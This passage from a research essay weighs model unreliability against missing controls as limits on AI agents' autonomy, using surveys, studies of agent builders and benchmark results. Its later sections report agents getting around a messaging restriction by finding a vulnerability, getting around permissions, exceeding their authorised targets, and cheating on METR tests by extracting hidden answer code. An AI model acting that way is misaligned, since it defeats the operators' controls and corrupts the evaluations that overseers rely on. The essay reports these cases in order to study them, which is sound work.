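| AvePoint | Governance software | Weak governance and visibility |

The obstacles these surveys report closely match the products their sponsors sell. Sponsors can produce this match in several ways, including through their choice of respondents and questions. *AI ambitions at risk* (2026), Confluent's press release for its survey, states that all 4,625 respondents were familiar with data streaming. Monte Carlo's published results concern readiness, tracing and rollback, so they can show that monitoring is weak but not that it matters more than the model's mistakes.

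Sponsors also choose which results to headline. Confluent's press release opens with the 72% of IT leaders who say a lack of real-time data infrastructure is stalling their AI projects. It then reports the 66% who named data as a barrier to agents, but omits the skills and reliability answers, which both scored higher. The gap between reliability and data was wider in Australia. KBI.Media's *AI ambitions at risk*, whose headline is also about infrastructure, reports 70% for model reliability and 60% for data.

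The pattern is stronger in the surveys' publicity than in the respondents' answers. Confluent's respondents did not rank its product area first. In the Workato and Amazon survey, the leading challenge was security and privacy, ahead of the disconnected systems that Workato's software is meant to connect. In Denodo's study, 67% struggled with data security and access controls, more than struggled to find good data, but this is weak evidence against the pattern because Denodo's software also controls access.

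Reliability complaints are stronger evidence when they come from these surveys, because most of the sponsors sell software that surrounds a model and would profit more from hearing that the problem lies outside the model. AvePoint (2026), for instance, writes that adoption is "not constrained by interest or capability" but depends on whether firms can govern and control AI. The 68% of Confluent's respondents who worried about language models' reliability seem to disagree, as do the engineers whom Pan and colleagues studied.

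But vendors can turn a complaint about reliability into a reason to buy their products. ChapsVision, which sells advanced systems for retrieving company documents, argues that agents without such systems have limited reliability. Confluent, which sells data streaming platforms, reports that 88% of its respondents say these platforms help get agent projects moving. Their argument has some merit, because poor data can make even a flawless agent err, and an executive who sees only the error may blame the model. Some of the reliability complaints are therefore probably about data, but surveys like these cannot show how many.

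Consultancies sell advice on nearly every obstacle, so it is harder to predict which ones they will stress, but they benefit if clients feel unprepared. Avanade's chief executive, commenting on the company's survey, said that most organisations were using AI to improve a business model that AI should be replacing, and Avanade sells help with that kind of change.

A vendor survey can still show that a problem is common. Half of the senior leaders Monte Carlo surveyed had discovered an agent using data or systems they hadn't known about, and nothing about the sponsor makes that implausible. But a vendor's survey can't establish that the problem it emphasizes outweighs one it asked about vaguely or not at all. Comparing answers to the same question is safer than comparing headline percentages from different surveys.

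### What official statistics cover

National statistical offices have no product to sell and survey far more firms, but they mostly ask why a firm does not use AI at all. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes the special AI questions behind some of the Census results. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those the bureau contacted.

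North Carolina's commerce department has published the reasons businesses in the state gave for not using AI, and they closely match the national results. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that about 63% of businesses with no plans to use AI said it did not apply to them. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge, another 22% cited privacy or security, and only 7% cited cost. Businesses could choose more than one reason. Answers from businesses that see no use for AI don't help determine whether, for example, a retailer's refund agent needs a better model or a spending cap.

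The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in July 2026 that 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. In that group, 41% said nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI. A lack of expertise was among the obstacles the others cited most. The responses came from 38,637 businesses of all sizes, so they are a better guide to ordinary firms than vendor surveys are, but they provide little information about agents. ONS counts a firm as a user if it ticks any technology on a list that includes language models, image creation and robotics. The list does not include agents, though ONS is exploring ways to measure "agentic workflows".

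Other official surveys have a similar gap. Ferrando and colleagues' data cover predictive tools, generative tools and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed steps on a computer). The form for an earlier US supplement, archived by omb.report, listed "virtual agents or chat bots" as a single category. The Census Bureau asked in its 2025–26 questionnaire whether AI had performed a task that an employee used to do. A firm would answer yes whether or not someone checked the result.

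DSIT did ask about agents, which only 7% of the firms that used AI had. Among the 194 firms that used or planned to use agents, 32% reported significant barriers to implementing them, compared with 18% for tools that process and generate text. DSIT did not separate causes such as poor reliability and missing permissions. In follow-up interviews with 100 businesses, few people had heard of agentic AI and very few could explain how it worked, so even these figures are uncertain. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) also mentions agents. Its survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries found that time, maintenance costs and a lack of skills held firms back from using digital tools, but the sample is not representative.

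Even honest surveys can produce very different figures. Around the turn of 2026, the Census Bureau found that 18% of US firms used AI. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), based on surveys of senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, gives an average of 69%, and ONS cites a figure of 78% for the United States alone. ONS explains that the lower estimates count use in particular business functions, while the higher ones count any use in the firm, and that larger firms report more use. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau also changed its own question, which covered AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025 and then any business function. If surveys differ this much on whether firms use AI, a gap of a few points between two obstacles to using agents is little evidence that one matters more than the other.

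### Wide autonomy with weak controls

The Avanade results look contradictory. Between 54% and 59% of decision-makers, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. Pogorelec reports that 87% of the same people said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 46% reported this level of autonomy for conversational AI or virtual agents and also wanted better controls.

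The autonomy figures probably overstate how much independence firms give AI agents. They cover predictive analytics and robotic process automation as well as agents, and firms have run the first two for years without step-by-step approval. They may also include simple chatbots whose mistakes do little harm. The question combines two levels of autonomy, so an agent that pays refunds of up to $20 counts the same as one that handles every return from start to finish. The respondents were managers describing what they believed their own teams' systems could do.

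ChapsVision's survey gives another reason for doubt. In it, 51% of executives said they had agents in production, but only 24% described systems that could choose and use tools to complete a task. Only 13% said they could easily tell an agent from a chatbot. The Harvard survey's question, from July 2025, was stricter, and just 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or non-core work. The words "fully trust" and "core" could by themselves explain much of the difference from Avanade's results, although models also improved a great deal in the 16 months before those results appeared.

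People also check AI more often than the Avanade figures suggest, at least in ordinary firms. In DSIT's survey, 67% of businesses that used AI applied significant human input or checking to its output, and only 2% applied none. Few of those interviewed had a set procedure for this, and checking was usually up to whoever used the tool.

Even after these deductions, many firms appear to run agents without the controls they say they need. In Monte Carlo's survey, 64% said their organisation had deployed agents faster than their teams felt prepared to support. Among the engineers and architects who said so, 36% could not switch off or roll back a failing agent within minutes. ChapsVision found that 53% of organisations with true agents had no policies specific to them. In its full sample, only 44% could stop all agent sessions at once, and 34% could manage identities and access rights for individual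 agents. Osterman Research found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for employees' use of unapproved agents.

A missing control is a barrier to autonomy only if the firm withholds autonomy because of it. Suppose two retailers have no way to reverse a batch of wrong refunds. One has an employee approve every refund until it has built a rollback procedure, so the missing control is a barrier. The other lets the agent pay refunds anyway and accepts the risk. Both would say in a survey that they need better controls, so the 87% in the Avanade survey includes both kinds of firm.

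The second retailer's behaviour seems common. Among companies in the Avanade survey that had deployed or expanded AI at speed, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems and 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. Most of the businesses that DSIT interviewed said worries about trust had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. These results weaken the claim that missing controls explain most of the caution about autonomy, but don't refute it, because surveys of firms with working agents leave out the firms that held back. ChapsVision found extensive governance in government and defence but very few agents in production, and suggested that the governance requirements were slowing deployment.

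In the Avanade survey, 87% of respondents said that AI initiatives needed quicker authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of those people also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. But authorising an AI project is a different decision from approving an agent's individual actions. A committee may take six months to approve a refund agent and then let it pay refunds without anyone monitoring them.

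If controls were the main constraint, firms with better controls should give their agents more autonomy. Published survey results allow only rough comparisons. Among companies with revenue above $5 billion, 70% told Vanson Bourne that they needed a better approach to control, compared with 90% of those between $500 million and $5 billion. This could mean that larger companies have built more of the controls they need. But ChapsVision found that only 33% of organisations with more than 100,000 employees had agent-specific policies, the lowest rate of any size group. Neither result comes with figures for how much autonomy companies in each size group give their agents.

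Monte Carlo's data suggest that better organisation can go with slower deployment. Where engineering teams alone were accountable for failures, 70% of the engineers and architects expected to rebuild much of what they had deployed, and 63% had found agents with unauthorised access. Where engineers and leaders shared responsibility, the figures were 22% and 39%. Sekuj associates shared responsibility with slower, more deliberate deployment. More cautious firms may simply be more likely to share responsibility, so the comparison does not show that sharing it prevents problems.

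ChapsVision came close to asking firms what would change their decision, which is the most useful question for separating the two explanations. Its respondents chose up to three capabilities they most needed to use agents for more valuable work. Higher accuracy came first at 47%, followed by better reasoning at 38% and greater predictability at 37%, while 34% chose the ability to observe and trace what agents do. Among firms that already had true agents, the share choosing accuracy was 55%. These results favour the view that models are too unreliable, but observation and tracing was the only control among the published answers, so executives waiting for a rollback procedure or narrower permissions had no option to choose that.

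## Studies of the teams that build agents

Engineers who build agents see failures that executives only hear about. When an agent issues a wrong refund, the engineers can often tell whether the model misread the policy, the order record was out of date, or the payment system accepted a request it should have rejected. Academic researchers questioned several groups of these engineers in 2025 and 2026. Most of the researchers have no product to sell, though companies including Amazon, Google and IBM helped fund the largest study.

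### What builders ranked first

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned agents in production or pilot use. Among the builders of these agents, 38% ranked "core technical performance" first, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for transparency and governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main bottleneck.

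The builders sorted five categories by importance "for ongoing development and production deployment". The figures seem to favour the view that models are too unreliable, but the builders were not asked to choose between models and controls.

| Category | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Core technical performance | Robustness and reliability, scale, speed, computing resources |
| Data and model integrity | Data quality, changes in data or tasks over time, version tracking |
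| System integration and validation | Old systems, testing, security |
| Transparency and governance | Explaining decisions, bias, who is accountable |
| Compliance and user trust | Privacy, regulation, users' confidence |

Spending caps, approval gates and rollback don't clearly fit any category in this list. An engineer who lacked a rollback procedure could have counted it under robustness or system integration. "Governance" mostly meant explaining an agent's decisions and deciding who is accountable for them, so the 3% is weak evidence about permissions or monitoring. The leading category also includes slow responses and computing limits, which are unrelated to whether an agent is right.

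Only 29 people answered the question, which was in an optional second part of the survey. The percentages therefore represent 11 people, five people and one person. The remaining 12 put data or system integration first. Even if these 29 had been a random sample, a result of 38% would be compatible with a true share of about 23% to 56%.

The interviews give a better idea of what builders mean by reliability. In the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Pan and colleagues describe three patterns of failure:

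- Tests covered too few situations, so teams relied on experts to review the output while they built better tests (seven cases).
- Agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when they had to combine different kinds of data (five cases).
- Old systems, with their security and compliance requirements, limited what the agent could do (five cases).

Only the mistakes on complex tasks come mainly from the model. Thin test coverage is a verification problem, and an old system that cannot give an agent narrow access rights is partly a control problem. The same version defines reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a given time in a given environment. By that definition, a retailer that adds a check to block wrong payments makes its refund agent more reliable without changing the model. Builders who call reliability their biggest problem may therefore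 want a better model, better tests or better systems around the agent.

### The projects that never shipped

Pan and colleagues looked for agents that had reached users, so their results are a poor guide to why other agents never do. Suppose ten retailers build refund agents, and six give up because their payment systems cannot restrict what the agent may do. The other four have payment systems that can, so their remaining complaint is that the model makes mistakes. A study of those four would find that reliability is the main problem, even though missing controls stopped six of the ten projects. The results could also understate reliability problems, if most of the abandoned agents made too many errors.

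Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their professional network. They advertised the survey at an AI agents conference, at a developers' meetup, in an online course and on social media. These channels favour people who are enthusiastic about agents. Engineers also work mostly on technical performance, while a compliance department may handle the regulations. The researchers ask readers to treat the findings as qualitative evidence of how builders work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They now plan to audit deployed agents directly.

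### How unreliable agents reach production

Pan and colleagues ask how so many agents can be in use if reliability is the main bottleneck. They call this a paradox and explain it by the restrictions that teams place on their agents. Six of the interviewed teams gave the agent read-only access. Three ran it in a sandbox or simulated environment, and one let it reach live systems only through a set of simplified commands. Another team gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting access rules.

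Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One insurance agent always looks up a patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each step alone but cannot choose a different goal.

The survey shows similar caution. The finding that 68% of agents are limited to ten steps is based on answers from 60 builders, 47% of whom reported at most four steps. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the sample, longer runs became more common. Builders can evidently make agents that run longer, but many choose shorter runs for production.

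Step counts are only a rough measure of autonomy. A refund agent that looks up an order, checks the returns policy and pays the customer takes only three steps, so it falls in the most restricted group even if nobody approves the payment. An agent that reads 200 documents before drafting a memo for a lawyer counts as far more independent, though only the lawyer can act on the memo.

The finding that 74% of teams depend on human evaluation comes from 31 builders, who could select every method that gave them confidence in their agent's output. Human methods included expert review, checking citations and deliberately trying to make the agent fail. The 74% is therefore the share of teams that use people somewhere in their evaluation, and it doesn't show that a person approves each action. About half the teams (52%) used another model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. In the interviews, every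 team with a model as judge also kept human reviewers. The model scored its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest.

Both sides can use these results. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), an evaluation of leading models on realistic tasks, cites them in support of the reliability explanation, that teams limit autonomy because models cannot yet work reliably for long periods without supervision. Pan and colleagues, in their summary for general readers, emphasise that developers deal with unreliability through "careful, restrictive system design rather than smarter artificial intelligence". Their account is closer to the view that controls matter most, since teams got useful work out of the models they had.

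One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* has an agent that diagnoses faults in live systems and writes a bug report, and an engineer then makes the repair. The team may withhold permission to make repairs because the agent's diagnoses are sometimes wrong, or because the team has no safe way to test a repair and no quick way to undo one. Read-only access makes sense in both cases, and the paper does not report what the team would allow if only the model improved, or only its ways of testing and undoing repairs.

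One of the 20 teams, unlike the others, lets its agent explore solutions without a fixed workflow. The agent moves code to a new version of Spark, a data-processing program. It works in a sandbox, and its changes must pass automatic tests before they enter the real code. These controls allowed the team to give the agent more freedom, whereas read-only access makes an agent safe by limiting what it can do. Because the arrangement depends on automatic tests, it supports the verification explanation as much as the controls explanation.

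Conference speakers in roughly the same period put more weight on the systems around the model. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analyses 138 talks, selected from 234 that the researchers collected, all given between September 2024 and September 2025. A language model extracted the main points from each transcript, three other models checked them, and the researchers kept those that at least two of the three accepted. Su and colleagues conclude that connecting tools, designing workflows and setting up monitoring take more development time than work on the model's behaviour. They advise companies to build a "control plane", a central layer that directs agents' requests, monitors them and enforces the company's rules.

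Development time is a poor guide to what limits autonomy. A team might spend nine months connecting an agent to its payment system and one month on prompts, then keep the approval gate because the agent still misreads the returns policy. The speakers described uneven reliability and said that errors and invented answers had damaged users' confidence. Many teams responded by starting with simple tasks and expanding autonomy in stages as they tested the agent and collected feedback from real use. This approach requires both an agent that performs well and monitoring good enough to show that it does. Su and colleagues warn that talks may favour successes and vendors' own cases. Vendors of monitoring software also have a commercial incentive to give talks about monitoring.

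### When experiments outrun production

Agents that work in trials but never enter regular use are a more direct sign that something other than the model is preventing adoption. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) looked for such cases in software engineering by interviewing 16 practitioners from 12 companies. They graded each company from 0 to 5 by its most advanced use of AI in production.

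Seven companies were at Level 1, where employees use AI assistants. Four were at Level 2, where agents handle limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults. One was at Level 3, where people direct several agents that pass work to each other. No company had reached the levels where agents build or repair whole systems, and no participant described an agent completing a stage of the development process alone.

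In four of the 12 companies, experiments had gone further than production. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues attribute this to two causes. The agents lacked information that the company's own engineers had, because it was scattered across documents, code and departments, or concerned in-house languages and tools that were rare in the models' training data. The companies also had no way to verify at scale that an agent's output did what they intended. Automatic tests can find a crash or a known type of bug, but they can't show that a program satisfies the purpose of a safety regulation, and people can't judge that as fast as agents produce work.

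A company subject to safety regulation had both problems. It built an experimental group of agents that broke possible malfunctions into smaller scenarios, assessed the severity of each and produced a table of safety requirements. A person evaluated only the final result. But for safety work the company needed documented limits on how a tool could behave, and it could not write them for a system whose output varied. One participant said, "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool". The company's document search handled direct questions well but failed on questions that spanned requirements, architecture, regulations and code. A more advanced search that followed links between documents did better, but staff had to define its scope in advance for each use.

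This example could reasonably count as evidence for the reliability explanation, because unpredictable output is a fault of the model. But a lower error rate alone would not solve the company's problem. The company needs either a model whose failures it can predict or a way to check each result without an engineer reading it. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues give no error rate for the risk-assessment agents, so the agents may also have been too inaccurate to use.

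A control can make the model less reliable. To protect confidential code, another of the four companies ran models on its own machines, and these were less capable than the larger models available in the cloud. Its code-review agents still reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours, but only on limited tasks, and the company did not let agents run the whole process.

The Level 3 company had a single cloud platform and few old systems, which removed much of the information problem. It got further than the others, but people still had to judge whether its agents' output was right. Although this is only one company, its experience suggests that better access to information allows more use of agents without solving the verification problem.

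The other eight companies reported no experiments beyond their production level, so the study gives little support to the idea that most firms have agents capable of more autonomy than they are allowed. It doesn't rule the idea out either, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and interviewed only one person at each of four large companies. Those interviewees may not have known about experiments in other departments.

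### Builders' problems with newer models

When Pan and colleagues interviewed teams, the leading models those teams used included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, both now well behind the best models. If weak models were the only problem, builders should be complaining less now.

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, provide the closest comparison. From February to May 2026, they interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering, and later surveyed 80 more. Eighteen of the 20 lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. Some had old tests that could reject a better solution than the one the test writers had in mind. An agent could score differently on two identical runs, so a team could not tell whether a change had improved it. One participant said that public benchmarks became useless within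 about three months because developers optimised for them. Repeating a full evaluation after every change could cost too much.

These complaints came from software, where checking is supposed to be easiest. The participants and questions differ from those in *Measuring Agents in Production*, so the two studies cannot measure a trend, but they do suggest that verification remained difficult after a generation of better models. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports similar difficulty in a smaller survey of 27 companies connected to a startup accelerator, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Only three had structured test data and automated evaluation, and 63% reported low confidence because they lacked reliable evaluation. That answer does not show whether a company doubts its agent because it has seen the agent fail or because it cannot tell whether the agent fails.

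Lyu and colleagues found that an agent's behaviour can change when a provider updates the underlying model, even if the agent's builders have changed nothing. One team that Pan and colleagues studied kept older models running beside newer ones for this reason. So even where reliability is the constraint, autonomy may rise slowly after a better model is released, because teams have to test the agent again before they trust it.

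Some of the restrictions that builders add may disappear as models improve. One participant in Lyu and colleagues' study said that fallback procedures written for weaker models had become "shackles" on stronger ones. Others expected agents to still need fast verification and good management of the information they see. If a team uses a fixed workflow because its model plans badly, it can drop the workflow when a better model arrives. But a firm would want spending limits and access rights even for a very good agent, as it does for its employees.

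Other teams had given agents freedom without adequate controls. Participants said that builders sometimes avoided safeguards that would reduce performance, and one said, "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". In one production system, an agent that was not allowed to broadcast messages spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. The persistence that lets an agent finish a long task can also help it get around a weak control, so a more capable model may need stronger controls. In the survey, 81% rated enforcing high-risk limits outside the agent's instructions as effective, for example by intercepting its commands, restricting its access or requiring a person's approval.

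Lyu and colleagues caution that people who build agents may describe them too favourably. Fifteen of their 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies, which have more computing power and more engineers than most firms. A retailer that buys a refund agent from a supplier may have neither the staff to test it nor access to its code.

### How users decide what to permit

Builders set an agent's limits, but users often decide what it may do within those limits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on how risky and wide-ranging an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access, and set firmer limits on sensitive data, privileged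 access, destructive commands and anything outside the task they had set.

A person may therefore let a model edit a file but stop the same model from deleting a database. This fits the prediction that autonomy will be greatest where someone can limit or reverse an action. Unreliability could also explain it, because the same error rate does more harm in deletions than in edits. What users permit also depends on how familiar they are with the agent, which suggests that some allow more as they learn how reliable it is.

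Users can also grant agents more permission for worse reasons. Their scrutiny varied with time pressure as well as with the importance of the task, and Salerno and colleagues advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend showing users more clearly whether an action can be reversed. Without knowing that, a developer approving a command cannot properly judge how reliable the agent needs to be.

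## Controlled tests of how reliable agents are

Builders and users judge agents partly by impression, but researchers can measure reliability more directly by giving many models the same tasks under the same conditions. Most published scores are averages, which don't show how failures are spread across tasks and runs or how much damage they do.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to process a return, and each step has a 99% chance of going right. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the whole return goes right only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Raising the reliability of each step by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, increases that to about 95%.

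The same multiplication applies to repeated jobs. An agent that succeeds on 90% of jobs completes eight in a row 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

Real errors are rarely independent, however. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have a 0.4% chance of completing a given task eight times in a row. Because the GPT-5 agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, it would do so on about 33% of the tasks.

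The clustering of failures helps a firm that can tell easy tasks from hard ones, like the retailer whose refund agent failed only on gift-card orders. But it also makes retrying less useful and means one misreading of the returns policy can affect every refund the policy covers.

Agents can also recover from errors. If the agent with 50 steps notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.8%, and about 90% of returns go right. Rabanser and colleagues tested one kind of recovery by making tools fail on purpose, with a 20% chance of a fault such as a time-out or a login error. Most models did almost as well as without the faults. But agents may be much worse at catching their own mistakes, because refunding the wrong amount doesn't produce an error message the way a time-out does. Recovery also depends on the firm's systems. An agent that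 notices it has overwritten a customer's address can restore the old one only if the database kept it.

### Consistency, robustness and severity

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds, changes bookings and processes cancellations. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions and altered data formats. The newest models were from mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

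They measure the consistency of results as

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

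Rewording instructions hurt performance more than broken tools did. Many models did worse when an instruction changed from something like "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", although the latest models handled rewording modestly better. This matters for a refund agent because customers word their own requests.

An agent's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong has two parts. *Calibration* means that its stated confidence matches its success rate, and *discrimination* means that it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that gets 90% of refunds right and reports 90% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer can't use that confidence to choose which refunds to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The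 GAIA results alone would therefore overstate the case for having a person check every refund.

Rabanser and colleagues measured severity by having a language model search the τ-bench transcripts for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation or skipping an identity check. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and a spending cap would limit the loss from many of them. They report severity separately from their overall reliability score.

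Developers also test for severe failures. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether an agent exceeds its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A better model can evidently remove a failure that a firm would otherwise need controls to stop. But an agent that passes 100 such trials without a violation could still have a true violation rate of up to about 3%.

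The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Two features of the measurements weaken this as evidence of a lasting reliability problem.

- Accuracy eventually forces consistency up. By the formula above, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs must score at least 0.64 for outcome consistency, and one that succeeds in 99% must score at least 0.96. Slow gains so far don't mean that better models will stay inconsistent. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good discrimination, though, so the remaining 1% of failures could still be impossible to predict.
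- Some apparent unreliability came from the test. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Accuracy rose, and so did predictability, because the answer key no longer marked confident, correct answers as wrong. But 26 tasks are few for measuring rare failures.

### Whole freelance projects

Each task in these benchmarks has a definite right answer. Clients often want work that is harder to grade, such as a product design or an animation. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 such projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly by buying past work from freelancers. Each project includes a written brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

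An agent receives the brief and the files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's on a three-point scale:

1. It satisfies the brief less well or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is better overall.

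The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but an agent could satisfy every item and still not meet professional standards. Their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time.

In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's product page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. If unreliable models are what holds firms back, this increase should soon lead them to give agents more autonomy in this kind of work.

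A client who gave Fable 5.2 ten of these projects could expect about four acceptable results, but would have to inspect all ten to find them. That could still be worthwhile, since the client loses only the time spent looking at a bad logo before rejecting it. But the success rate is too low to justify sending the work to customers unseen. The automation rate also counts one result per project, so it doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same brief.

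The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, which makes its tasks neater than most freelance work. But a real client can ask for revisions and might accept an agent's second attempt.

Newer models also fall short on work closer to an office job. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Unreliability is a convincing explanation for why firms withhold autonomy on work this broad, because a control that blocked every bad result would leave about half the work undone. Many firms want agents for narrower jobs, where the models may do much better.

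### What time horizons mean at 50% and 80%

METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a human expert. It fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reads the 50% and 80% horizons from it. Both horizons measure task difficulty. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can run alone for 12 hours, which complicates Anthropic's comparison of horizons with real sessions.

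Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page based on METR's data file as of October 2026, gives both horizons for models released up to April.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

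Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% thus makes the tasks a model can handle four to ten times shorter. It can also change which model looks best. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Leading models now have a 50% horizon of about a work week. If the ratio has held, their 80% horizon is between four and ten hours.

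Even 80% reliability is far below what unattended work often requires. For delegation to be worthwhile, the agent that pays suppliers' invoices had to be right 99% of the time without an automatic check and 96.6% of the time with one. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview gives a task length of about 16 minutes at 96.6% and between three and four minutes at 99%. On these figures, the check would let the firm delegate tasks that are more than four times as long but still short.

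The extension is only a rough guide. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve's shape is also doubtful in this range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A firm therefore can't infer much about an agent's error rate on short jobs from how long they take a person.

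METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, and Metavert reports METR's estimate of the doubling time as 129 days. At that rate, if the 50% horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon, models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length roughly nine to 14 months after they reach 50%. A firm that needs 80% success may be only about a year behind the headline figures, while one that needs 99% could be several years behind, if the curve is accurate at that level.

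The trend in time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, doubling times changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks used for the table. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one of these tasks, scoring philosophical arguments.

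Cheating adds further uncertainty. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Metavert also cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of agents used inside AI companies. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

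Firms that rely on automatic checks face the same problem. If an agent can pass a software test without fixing the fault, the test no longer makes it safe to leave the agent unsupervised. The remedy could be a model that cheats less or a test that the agent can't read or change, so cheating supports both explanations, unreliable models and missing controls.

### What controlled tests leave out

METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than paid work. They are self-contained, and a program can grade them. Agents performed substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks puts the leading models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours for September 2026. By his ratios, the horizon is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal work and nine in Google's. The true gap could be much smaller, because the extrapolation relies on a general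 index of AI capability, which may predict task length poorly.

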